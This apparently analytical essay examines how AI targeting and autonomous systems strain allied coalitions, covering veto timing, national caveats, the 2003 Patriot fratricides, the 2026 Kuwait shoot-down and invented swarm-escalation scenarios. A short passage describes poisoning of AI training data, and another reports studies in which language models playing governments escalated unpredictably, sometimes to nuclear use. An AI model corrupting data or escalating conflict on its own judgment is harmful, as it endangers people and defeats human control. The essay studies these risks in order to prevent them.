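Faster targeting tools give red-card officers less time to decide. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If one ally's aircraft had taken a fifth of those, a single red-card officer would have had about seven minutes for each. With the same share of the thousand decisions an hour that US Army leaders hoped for, the officer would have 18 seconds. A red card is a veto, so a task goes ahead if the officer doesn't respond. For decisions that come this fast, it would be safer to require a "yes" before the coalition uses an ally's weapon. Then, if the officer didn't respond in time, the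 coalition would go without one drone, but the ally's government wouldn't be committed to an attack it forbids.

### The nearest drone belongs to an ally

Software that matches weapons to targets has existed for years. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) describes a US exercise in which a sensor in space detected a simulated enemy ship and the network sent another platform for a closer look. AI then selected the best platform for the strike and passed the target's details to a nearby American destroyer. Choosing a platform would have been harder if the nearest ship had belonged to an ally.

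In an invented case, a truck carrying a rocket launcher will reach a town in 15 minutes, after which nobody will approve a strike. An allied drone is 3 minutes from the truck and a US drone is 12 minutes away. The US commander has approved the strike, and the AI tool assigns it to the nearest armed drone, the allied one. But the ally allows its drones to attack only to protect troops under fire, and no troops are under fire.

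If the tool has no record of that rule, the allied drone's operator receives the task and refers it to the red-card officer, which takes two minutes. The officer checks the rule with a legal adviser and refuses the task four minutes later. The US staff need another minute to assign their own drone. If the officer instead asks her capital for an exception, a reply within half an hour would be quick, and the drone stays where it is until she gets the reply.

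| What happens | Minutes before take-up | Minutes of flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool applies the ally's rule and picks the US drone | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| The tool picks the allied drone, and the officer refuses | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| The officer asks her capital, which agrees | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| The US drone sets off while the officer decides | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The coalition misses the truck in the two cases where the drone that will attack waits for an answer. Sending the US drone at once avoids this without any new software, though it uses fuel and leaves another part of the valley uncovered.

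To apply the rule on its own, the tool would need data on each drone's owner, that owner's current caveats and the reason for the strike. Some caveats, such as a ban on attacks within 500 metres of a school, are easy to code. Others depend on judgement. A patrol that hears distant shots may or may not be "under fire", and two governments may define the term differently. For those cases, the tool should record which officer to ask and on what channel instead of guessing.

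The tool also needs a record of which kinds of help each caveat forbids, because replacing the ally's weapon may not be enough to comply. The allied drone could keep its camera on the truck while the US drone attacks. Some governments might accept that, but others might regard it as taking part in a strike they had forbidden.

Caveats can be secret too, because an enemy who learned that one country's drones never attack near schools would park its vehicles beside them. Each ally could therefore keep its rules on its own computer, which would return only "yes", "no" or "ask" for a proposed task. The coalition's tool would get an answer in a second without holding a copy of the rules.

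Known caveats cause surprisingly little delay. If drones are scattered at random and the rules exclude 40% of them, the nearest permitted drone is on average 29% farther away than the nearest drone of any kind. The average distance is proportional to one over the square root of the share of drones still permitted, so it triples only when about nine in ten are excluded. In this example, an unrecorded caveat causes a seven-minute delay, however many other drones are available.

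Three officers propose a planning tool for this problem in War Room's *The End of the “Just-in-Time” Coalition*. They complain that staff who work with foreign special forces track partners' abilities in spreadsheets that can't show how political caveats would affect a new crisis. They want an AI-enabled database, built on measured results from exercises, that would show where caveats would restrict action. The tool is untested, but it would help planners decide where to base drones. They would still need to ask an ally even if the database predicted that it would probably agree, and a busy staff might be tempted to skip that step.

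### Where allies' laws differ

The ally's rule about troops under fire is a policy that its government can change overnight, but treaty obligations are harder to waive. Most NATO members, though not the United States, have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter bomblets. The convention lets its members fight beside countries that use these weapons, but a member may not expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition.

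If a British officer uses a shared tool to request fire from a US battery and the software selects cluster shells, she has probably not broken the rule, because she asked for fire but not for that shell. If the tool instead lets her choose from a ranked list and she picks the cluster shells, she probably has broken it. The tool's design can therefore affect whether an ally acts lawfully.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and allies disagree about whether to write one. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea were among the sponsors of draft articles that mostly apply the existing law of war. Few weapons in use today are completely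 outside human control by any definition, so both groups could lawfully use most of the same drones. But the political gap has grown, and in November 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that most of its European allies supported.

Allies can also restrict the use of systems they don't own. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2019 survey in which 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. South Korea and Germany together hosted more than 60,000 US troops. He suggests that either government might object to an ally using AI-enabled lethal weapons on its territory. The survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed opinions, but host governments can still object.

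### Coordination among willing allies

An ally might refuse a task for legal or political reasons. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, argues that AI also makes cooperation harder for allies who want to help, both in coordinating forces in the field and in making decisions together. In his view, AI worsens existing difficulties, and he expects the most trouble in ad hoc coalitions without NATO's institutions.

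In the field, he expects a split between countries that have military AI and countries that don't. He cites NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, where a handful of countries did most of the bombing because many members had few precision-guided munitions or too little training with them. If AI becomes essential to combat, the countries that have it may again do most of the fighting and resent the others.

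Later evidence supports this only in part. Ukraine is much poorer than most NATO members but has become a leader in drone warfare, because small drones and much of their software are cheap. In The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, Airis Rikveilis, the national security adviser to Latvia's prime minister, argues that modern technology can give smaller states "asymmetric advantages". But few countries could build a large targeting system like Maven, and those that use someone else's depend on its owner for access and updates.

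His point about data has held up better. Allies usually share finished reports without the technical details, but an AI model needs large amounts of raw data, and a raw image file can reveal how good the camera is. Countries also worry about what a partner will do with the data. He writes that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. In 2025 Byman and NATO's lessons-learned centre both found much the same reluctance to share data.

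The last strain on coordination is deception. An enemy can "poison" an AI system by slipping false examples into its training data. Researchers did this to software that reads road signs, which then mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. A poisoned military system might overlook launchers or label a clinic as a barracks. When allies pool their data, one member's weak security exposes them all. If each of 32 countries had an independent 2% chance of letting in poisoned data during a year, there would be a 48% chance that at least one did.

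He also fears faked orders, especially in multinational headquarters where officers don't know each other's procedures. He cites a 2019 case in which criminals cloned an executive's voice and got an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. The technique has since become more effective, and in 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake colleagues. The best-known wartime attempt, a March 2022 video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender, was much less successful, and he rebutted it the same day. Soldiers also have codes and call-backs to verify an order, which a company's finance department may lack. These protect a coalition only if every member uses them and knows how the others use them.

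### Speed, opacity and mistrust

The second half of the argument is that AI can leave governments or commanders less time to negotiate decisions they have to take together, because it can find targets sooner and help the enemy act faster. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of a rival about to move its missile launchers out of their garrisons. Allies might disagree about how to respond, and the launchers would scatter while the allies negotiated.

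An incident in Poland shows that speed is mainly a problem for decisions that allies haven't prepared. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down, with support from an Italian radar plane and a German Patriot missile unit. They could act before formal consultations among the allies because NATO already had rules and an integrated command for defending its airspace. The jets had crews, so the case is not evidence about AI targeting. Shooting down an intruder is also easy to prepare for, while an attack on launchers inside Russia would be far harder to agree in advance because governments would want to know why it had become necessary.

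He is also concerned about opacity. A commander can ask an analyst to justify a conclusion, but it is often impossible to trace how a neural network reached one. Allies may also differ in how far they trust such a system. In a 2018 survey, 13% of Japanese, 25% of Americans and 43% of Turks agreed with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence". The respondents were members of the public judging AI in general, so the figures are weak evidence of how officers would treat a particular tool.

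Allies' unequal ability to check a model is a stronger reason for concern. An American officer who doubts a US model can ask for its test results or speak to its developers, but secrecy rules may prevent the liaison officer in the valley from doing either.

Lin-Greenberg also warns that enemies could fake videos in which leaders insult their allies or question their commitments. Mistrust has disrupted joint decisions since he wrote, but the most damaging material has often been real. In March 2024 Russian state media released a genuine recording of German air force officers discussing cruise missiles for Ukraine, which embarrassed Berlin in front of its allies. A year later the United States openly paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. AI's contribution to mistrust between allies is so far the least proven part of his case, though fakes might do more damage in a crisis that lasts hours,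 when leaders have no time to check them.

### AI as a translator

Some NATO officials expect AI to have the opposite effect and help different forces work together. The Strategist's report on a December 2025 panel in Sydney, organised by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suggests that AI could become the "connective tissue" of multinational forces. One panellist, Marco Criscuolo, an acting deputy assistant secretary general at NATO, described operations that span five domains (such as land and sea), three levels of command and five levels of classification. That makes 75 combinations, not counting the countries involved. He said that coordinating all this in real time was impossible without AI.

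NATO has about 2,000 standards to give its members' forces a minimum of interoperability, the ability to exchange information and act together. Criscuolo suggested that in the long run AI could translate between national standards, so that allies would spend less on the standards themselves. If each of the 32 members kept its own format, 496 pairs of countries would need translation between their systems, far too many for engineers to write and maintain by hand.

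Translation software works well for coordinates, units of measurement and message layout, but it is riskier for categories that help determine whether forces may fire. Military data links distinguish an "unknown" aircraft from a "suspect" one and a "hostile" one, and a pilot's rules may allow an attack only on the last. If an ally's system has a single category, "probable enemy", the software has to translate it as either "suspect" or "hostile". If the result is "hostile", the software has in effect relaxed the rules on firing. Allies should agree on exact definitions for a few such terms and leave the rest to translation software.

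The panel's view is an expectation rather than a trial result, and it is compatible with much of Lin-Greenberg's. AI may well solve the problem of incompatible formats while governments remain just as reluctant to release data or give up a veto.

### What allies have tried

In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven for its military headquarters from Palantir, the American company that makes it. The purchase took six months, which is very fast for the alliance. A common tool should reduce the inequality that Lin-Greenberg predicted, because officers from countries without such a system can use it while serving on a NATO staff.

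NATO owns a fleet of radar planes and five large surveillance drones, but its members own nearly all the other sensors and weapons, and Maven doesn't change that. What Maven shows a NATO commander therefore depends on what members contribute, and most of the weapons it might recommend belong to a member nation that may have placed a caveat on their use. A useful test would be to give the system targets for which the best-placed weapon is off limits, and see whether it recommends another weapon or sends staff to ask an officer who has to refuse.

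AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone further in sharing machines. In April 2023 the three countries flew and drove a joint swarm at Upavon in southern England to find and track military vehicles. They exchanged AI models between their systems and retrained some of the models while the drones were in the air. In 2025 operators at a centre in Australia remotely controlled the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine *Excalibur* in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away.

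These trials are good evidence that close allies can connect their machines. They are weaker evidence about authority, because finding vehicles and steering a submarine don't require anyone to approve an attack. The hardest question is who should approve changes to a shared model. If an Australian engineer retrains a model in flight and a British drone then marks a different set of vehicles, an ally has changed what the British operator sees. In combat, Britain would presumably want to approve that change first, but waiting for approval would remove the advantage of retraining in flight.

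Each country can also leave, and a shared system has to allow for that. The War Room essay recommends working out beforehand how to disconnect or limit data links when a partner reduces its cooperation. For an AI tool, the plan should cover whether the other members may keep using a model trained on the departing country's data.

### Kuwait, 2 March 2026

The most serious recent accident between allied forces happened on the third day of the US war with Iran. CENTCOM's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. No public evidence indicates that AI identified the fighters as targets, so the case is about identification between allied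 commands, not autonomy.

CENTCOM did not specify whether "air defences" meant missile batteries on the ground or fighters in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Three unnamed sources, who knew only initial reports, told The Wall Street Journal that one F/A-18 fired three missiles. The War Zone relayed that account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) but could not confirm it.

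Laird gives a different account in an opinion article, *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, writing that Kuwaiti operators watching a cluttered radar picture mistook the jets for Iranian threats. Those operators could be a missile crew or the controllers who directed a fighter, so his account may not contradict the other reports. But it is his own reconstruction, not an official finding.

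No government has published a full explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses but gives no cause. It also mentions a September report by the Pentagon's inspector general, but that report assessed losses from operations between April and June, after the incident. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) also found that public information had not fully explained the mistaken identification.

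If a fighter pilot did fire, two safeguards should have come first. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot checks for a friendly IFF reply and, if there is none, flies close enough to identify the aircraft by sight. Even an aircraft with no transponder is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. He found the incident "perplexing" because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent such mistakes, and he said an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It is unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. A close look also does not guarantee a correct identification, as the loss of the two Black Hawks over Iraq showed.

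A red card would not have helped, since it withholds a country's forces from a task and Kuwait was defending its own airspace. The Kuwaiti shooter needed to know that three friendly jets were on that route. A common picture, a shared display of friendly, hostile and unknown forces, could have provided this if it was up to date and both countries' controllers and the shooter had access to it. An investigation would need to establish, among other things, whether they had one that morning.

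If an American controller had seen the danger, he might also have had to persuade a Kuwaiti counterpart to order a ceasefire, because he had no authority over a Kuwaiti pilot. Passing an urgent warning through a second chain of command takes too long once a missile is in flight. Allies can shorten the delay by agreeing that a ceasefire call from either country binds both. An enemy could imitate the call, as Lin-Greenberg warns, so it would need a code that both air forces can verify within seconds.

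Failed equipment and poor training can also cause accidents like this, even without separate national commands. The investigation that Seck describes found both after the *Gettysburg* shot down a jet from its own navy. The same faults can occur between allies. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that in 2003 a US battery near the Kuwaiti border, using the Patriot, an older automated air defence system, shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Inquiries found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew apparently lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot.

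Britain published its own inquiry into the Tornado in 2004, and the US Navy released its findings on the *Gettysburg* about a year after the accident, but the Kuwait investigation depends on two governments. The Americans have their crews' accounts and maintenance records, the Kuwaitis have the accounts and records of whoever fired and of the controllers on duty, and either government can keep what it has secret.

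## When autonomous systems answer to different commanders

The Kuwaiti who shot down three US jets and the American pilots flying them had different commanders, and neither command wanted the losses. Autonomous systems can cause the same kind of accident before an officer can call a foreign headquarters. Each system does what its commander permits and each commander stays within his authority, but the systems' combined actions produce a result that no commander chose.

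This definition excludes breakdowns, disobedience and hacking. In May 2026 a NATO warplane shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Gayle and Schultz (2026) report in *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace* that Ukraine had not asked to use Estonian airspace and accused Russia of taking control of the drone and redirecting it. If that is true, enemy interference had taken the drone out of its commander's control before the jet fired.

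### The forms it takes

The simplest problem that can arise between systems under different commanders is a collision. In August 2011, a US Air Force cargo plane and a US Army Shadow drone collided over Afghanistan. The plane's crew landed safely. A soldier was flying the drone remotely, so the collision did not involve an autonomous system.

A second form is jamming friendly links. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a drone and its operator use, so neither can receive the other's signal. It affects every receiver on that frequency within range, whoever owns it. US staffs keep a list of frequencies that their own jammers must avoid, but the list helps little when the enemy's drones use those frequencies too. Suppliers can also cut a friendly link by accident. According to Kyiv Post, President Zelensky said in October 2026 that a 161 km/h speed cap on Starlink satellite terminals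 in Ukraine was disconnecting and bringing down the interceptor drones that chase jet-powered Russian drones.

Two systems can also attack the same target and leave another untouched. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile avoids this within a salvo, according to The Straits Times, because the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. But suppose two commanders each fire ten missiles at the same group of 20 vehicles. If both salvoes use the same ranking, all 20 missiles go to the same ten vehicles and the other ten escape. That is worse than if each salvo picked its ten vehicles at random, in which case an average of five would escape.

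Friendly fire happens when a system or its overseer mistakes a friend for an enemy. The last form is a rapid exchange, in which each side's machines react to what the other's have just done. Unlike a collision, an exchange can continue and grow. The two sides can be enemies, or friends who don't recognise each other.

### Two swarms in one zone

In this invented example, a US brigade runs swarm A, which has orders to attack any radio emitter in a certain zone unless it is on a list of friendly transmitters. An allied battalion runs swarm B, which carries jammers and escorts supply trucks. B may defend itself against approaching drones, first by jamming them and then attacking them. The trucks' road crosses a corner of the zone. The allies chose that road this morning, but A's list dates from last night.

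Both swarms have a human in the loop, who must approve every hostile step.

| Time | Event | What the overseer sees | What the overseer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Two of A's scouts fly towards the trucks | B's overseer sees unknown drones closing in | Jamming |
| 20 seconds | The scouts lose their links | A's overseer sees a jammer in the zone that is not on the list | An attack on the jammer |
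| 50 seconds | A munition destroys one of B's drones | B's overseer sees an armed attack | Interceptors and stronger jamming |
| 70 seconds | The interceptors destroy three of A's drones | A's overseer sees an organised defence and a strong transmitter by the road | An attack on the transmitter |
| 100 seconds | A munition hits B's control vehicle and kills its crew | | |

Neither overseer was careless, and the information on their screens was accurate. An unlisted jammer was in the zone, and unknown drones were approaching the trucks. More staff, better training or a slower approval process on either side might not have changed any decision.

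Each overseer probably also became more confident, mistakenly, that the other swarm was hostile. Suppose that after 20 seconds A's overseer thought there was an 80% chance that the jammer belonged to the enemy. When A attacked, the other swarm fought back with interceptors. A friendly swarm would have been just as likely to fight back as an enemy one, so the overseer's estimate should have stayed at 80%.

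Both parts of the example have real counterparts. Russia has fitted some of its Shahed attack drones with jammers to protect them from interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Powerful jammers are also likely targets. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026) describes a Russian system of six trailers whose strong signal makes it easy to find and attack. But there seems to be no public record of two friendly swarms fighting each other, so the full sequence is conjecture.

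The example also depends on several lapses happening at once. If the allies had chosen another road, A's list had been up to date, or the drones could have identified each other, the exchange would not have begun. Competent staffs prevent most accidents by avoiding at least one such lapse, but it is unclear how often all of them would coincide when hundreds of units are moving.

### What a third person would have to see

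To stop the exchange, a third person would need to know that the jammer targeted by A is the drone B is about to lose, and that it is friendly. Neither overseer has that information. A's screen doesn't show who owns the emitter, and B's doesn't show who owns the attackers.

The third person also needs a way to reach both swarms in time. Suppose A's overseer has a doubt after 20 seconds and calls the brigade, which calls the coalition headquarters, which calls the allied battalion. If each call takes a minute, the battalion hears of the problem at 200 seconds, 100 seconds after its control crew has died. A person who can see both swarms on one screen and halt either directly would have perhaps 30 seconds from the first doubt before a munition hits, and 80 before anyone dies.

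The problem would be much easier to find before launch, when no one needs live video or quick reactions to spot it. Anyone who read the two orders side by side could see that A will attack whatever transmits in the zone and that B will transmit there if something approaches it. Thirty units make 435 pairs of orders, too many for a person to read closely each morning, but software can pick out the pairs that overlap in place and time for a person to study.

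The check requires little secret information. The allies would have to disclose where B will be, when it will be there, and that it may transmit, but they could keep its frequencies and how its jammers work secret. Someone has to repeat the check whenever a convoy changes its route, though, and officers who make late changes usually have the least time to report them.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

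The best official evidence comes from the use of the Patriot air defence system in the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Patriot doesn't use modern AI, but it has semi-automatic and automatic modes and can classify radar tracks and fire with little human help. A psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s writes in a 2017 report for the research institute CNAS that it was among the first US systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. In the two fatal cases, people made the decision to fire.

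The first was the loss of the British Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), shows that the Tornado and Patriot crews both followed their instructions. The Tornado's crew flew at the published speed and height for a return to the base. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired within their rules for self-defence.

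The computer had misclassified the jet as a missile because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado happened to meet those criteria as it started its descent. If the crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the shot, but it failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. All the coalition's aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

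The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a full connection to its headquarters, not that the machine chose its own actions. The US Army used the word in the same sense in a 2003 briefing, which said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

Command was also divided. A US-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriots. Planners wrote the return procedures for aircraft without taking into account where the batteries were or where their missiles could reach. Someone could have found this error by comparing the two plans.

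Central Command's investigation concluded that the battery had acted in "perceived self-defence, in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", according to FlightGlobal. The accident therefore fits the definition closely, although one faulty transponder played a large part in it.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, near Karbala in central Iraq. Here the units were in contact, which made things worse. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. The reports made all three teams "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This case is a challenge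 for anyone who proposes a common picture as a remedy, because the three teams took their agreement as confirmation when they had all misread the same aircraft.

The third accident is the closest real parallel to the two swarms. A Patriot battery wrongly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the pilot had thought the battery was an enemy one. As in the second and third rows of the table, a machine's mistake led a friendly force to attack it, but here the pilot made the decision and the exchange went no further.

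The board also explained why such accidents were likely. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties and had about 60 Patriot units, while the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. When friendly flights so outnumber missiles, even a very accurate classifier can be dangerous. For example, if the Patriots had correctly flagged all nine missiles and wrongly flagged just 1 friendly flight in 10,000, they would have raised about four false alarms, and nearly one alarm in three would have been for a friendly aircraft.

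US radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the Patriot batteries to hold fire, but they had little or no contact with the batteries, as MIT Technology Review noted in 2005. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". The Board's full report is classified, and the Board warned that data were often too scarce to establish exact causes.

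After the accidents, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The first change gave people more control, and the second gave the machines better information. Neither would have been enough alone, because the people at both batteries near Karbala and at the command centre were wrong too.

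### Ukrainian drones and Ukrainian jammers

Accounts from the war in Ukraine provide more recent evidence on crowded airspace. Most of the drones they describe have a human pilot, so the accounts show how separate units interfere with each other but not how autonomous systems behave.

Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator, said that jamming Russia's Zala reconnaissance drone also jams Ukraine's Shark because both use the same frequencies. Baker's *Ukraine’s electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* reports Zhluktenko's estimate that more than 60 drones might be flying over a single mile of the front. Zhluktenko also said that frightened infantrymen sometimes jam every frequency at once. This protects them for a few minutes but can blind every friendly drone nearby, including one that might have warned them of an attack.

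Some troops also destroy friendly drones by hand, cutting the optical-fibre cables that control them. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carried scissors for this. UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"*, relaying Business Insider, quotes Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics as calling friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He thought the losses were justified, since it may be better to shoot down anything like a drone that flies at you from less than 100 metres away. Rozhkov has a commercial interest, because his company sells replacements, and nobody has published a total for these losses.

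Units also make the opposite error and let enemy aircraft go. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, said that the pilots of interceptor drones often hesitate to attack an unfamiliar aircraft because it might belong to one of Ukraine's intelligence services and cost up to $300,000. Sometimes it is a Russian drone on its way home, according to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. If the intelligence services don't announce their flights, other units risk either shooting down friendly aircraft or letting Russian drones escape.

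Russian forces seem to have the same trouble. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, citing The Moscow Times, reports that mobile fire groups often don't know the flight paths of friendly drones. The soldiers then pass the wrecks off as Ukrainian to collect rewards, which gives them a reason not to check carefully. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that the Russians shoot down one in six of their own drones, according to Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*. The figure deserves little weight because he speaks for the other side and based it on intercepted messages. According to NV's *Russian Ka-52 shot down by its own forces, crew killed* (2025), the independent outlet The Insider has counted at least 17 Russian crewed aircraft lost to friendly fire since 2022. The latest was a helicopter, and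 Russian channels claimed that a jet shot it down after mistaking it for a drone.

Some units have far fewer problems of this kind. In one Ukrainian electronic-warfare company, a detection operator reports a drone's type and position within 20 to 30 seconds, and jamming operators then act together. Its commander told the publication Oboronka that his operators almost always recognise whose drone it is, because they can usually tell from the direction it is flying. Adevărul's *Războiul nevăzut. Cum blochează ucrainenii dronele rusești, undă cu undă* relays the interview. The company has trained specialists and one commander, which probably explains much of why it has fewer problems than infantrymen with a jammer.

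A single order there now sets off five or six jammers at once. This is more efficient, but one wrong order can now disrupt friendly drones across a wider area. Coordination between units is less orderly. Specialists interviewed for LB.ua's *Вічні перегони. Як розвивається український РЕБ під час війни* (2026) listed coordination and a shortage of staff among the problems of Ukrainian jamming. The equipment that units have to coordinate is also growing. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a large antenna near the Belarusian border that forms part of Kyiv's air defences.

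Greater autonomy would protect drones from friendly jamming by removing the need for a radio link, but without that link an operator can't call a drone back when a friendly unit moves into its path. Little is recorded about such drones in combat. A Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that two years earlier, near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they met killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). This was a single test by one manufacturer. Given those instructions, Ukrainian troops were safe only if they were not in the area.

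### Exchanges that grow

Whether an exchange of attacks grows or dies out depends on both sides' rules for retaliating. Suppose that for every ten drones that attack it, swarm A sends 20 in reply and swarm B sends 6. Even though B sends fewer drones than attacked it, each full round multiplies the number of attackers by 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, so an attack by ten drones grows to 62 after ten rounds. If B sent only 4 for every ten, the multiplier would be 0.8, and the attack would shrink to about one drone after ten rounds.

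A's rule is the same in both cases, so testers could not find out whether swarm A was safe by examining it alone. They would also need B's rule, which an ally may treat as secret and an enemy certainly will.

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers' pricing programs were accidentally driving up the price of a textbook about flies on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, until one reached $23.7 million. The prices kept rising because nobody was monitoring them, even though the programs were simple and changed their prices only about once a day.

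The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is strong evidence that automated systems with different owners can drive each other to a result that none of the owners wanted. US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. US regulators later found that automated traders had bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, largely with each other, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's safeguard then paused trading in that contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. However, the crash involved older automation, and a battlefield has no equivalent of the exchange, which handles every order and can halt them all.

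Evidence about war itself comes mainly from wargames. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND had experts play through a future crisis in East Asia. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. However, the players and organisers had to imagine how the machines would behave, so the result reflects their expectations more than the behaviour of real machines.

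Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in a simulation, each time using copies of a single model to play eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated crises, and in 95% of them at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. In both studies the models played governments, which could deliberate between moves and make verbal threats. The results are a reason for caution about AI advice in a crisis, but they provide almost no information about how two swarms would behave over a road.

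*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where systems with compatible goals fail to act together, from conflict, where their goals clash. Two allied swarms that fight each other are miscoordinated. There is more hope of fixing this than a conflict, because both commanders want to.

One safeguard requires no cooperation between commanders. If each limits his own swarm's replies to fewer drones than attacked it, both multipliers are below one, so their product is too, and the exchange dies out whatever the other side's exact rule is. But a swarm under real attack would also reply with fewer drones than attacked it, which few commanders would accept against an enemy. They might accept it for the first minute against an opponent they have not identified.

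### Five remedies compared

The main remedies differ in how quickly they act, how well they survive jamming and how much the units have to trust each other.

| Remedy | Speed | Under jamming | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander for the area | As fast as one person can decide and reach both units | Fails for any unit that loses contact | Very high, because an ally hands over control |
| Separate zones or time slots | Immediate, because the units agreed beforehand | Keeps working | Low, because each side only has to keep to its share |
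| IFF and a common picture | Seconds | Degrades or fails | Moderate, because allies share codes and positions |
| Shared machine protocol | Fractions of a second | Works only over surviving links | High, because each side relies on the other's software |
| Stop signal | Seconds, once someone sends it | Fails, unless silence also means stop | High, because an ally can halt one's attack |

A single commander for the area could have read both swarms' orders and moved the trucks to another road. This is the obvious solution within one army, but allied governments keep vetoes, for good reasons, that limit what such a commander can order. A single commander also doesn't guarantee that every unit has the information it needs, since the *Gettysburg* shot down a jet from its own carrier group.

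Keeping systems in separate zones requires the least trust and no radio link. Ukrainian drone operators improvise such zones by messaging neighbouring units to agree on times and directions for safe flights, UNIAN reports. The Defense Science Board recommended a permanent version of the same idea, safe return corridors for aircraft. But a corridor protects a pilot only if every air-defence crew knows where it is. Zones also do little against jamming, because radio noise crosses their boundaries.

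Time slots can separate jammers from friendly links in the same place, but they waste time. If two units take 10-minute turns with 2-minute safety gaps between them, each can operate for 10 minutes in every 24, or 42% of the time. With four units, the share falls to 21%. An enemy who works out the schedule can also attack in the gaps.

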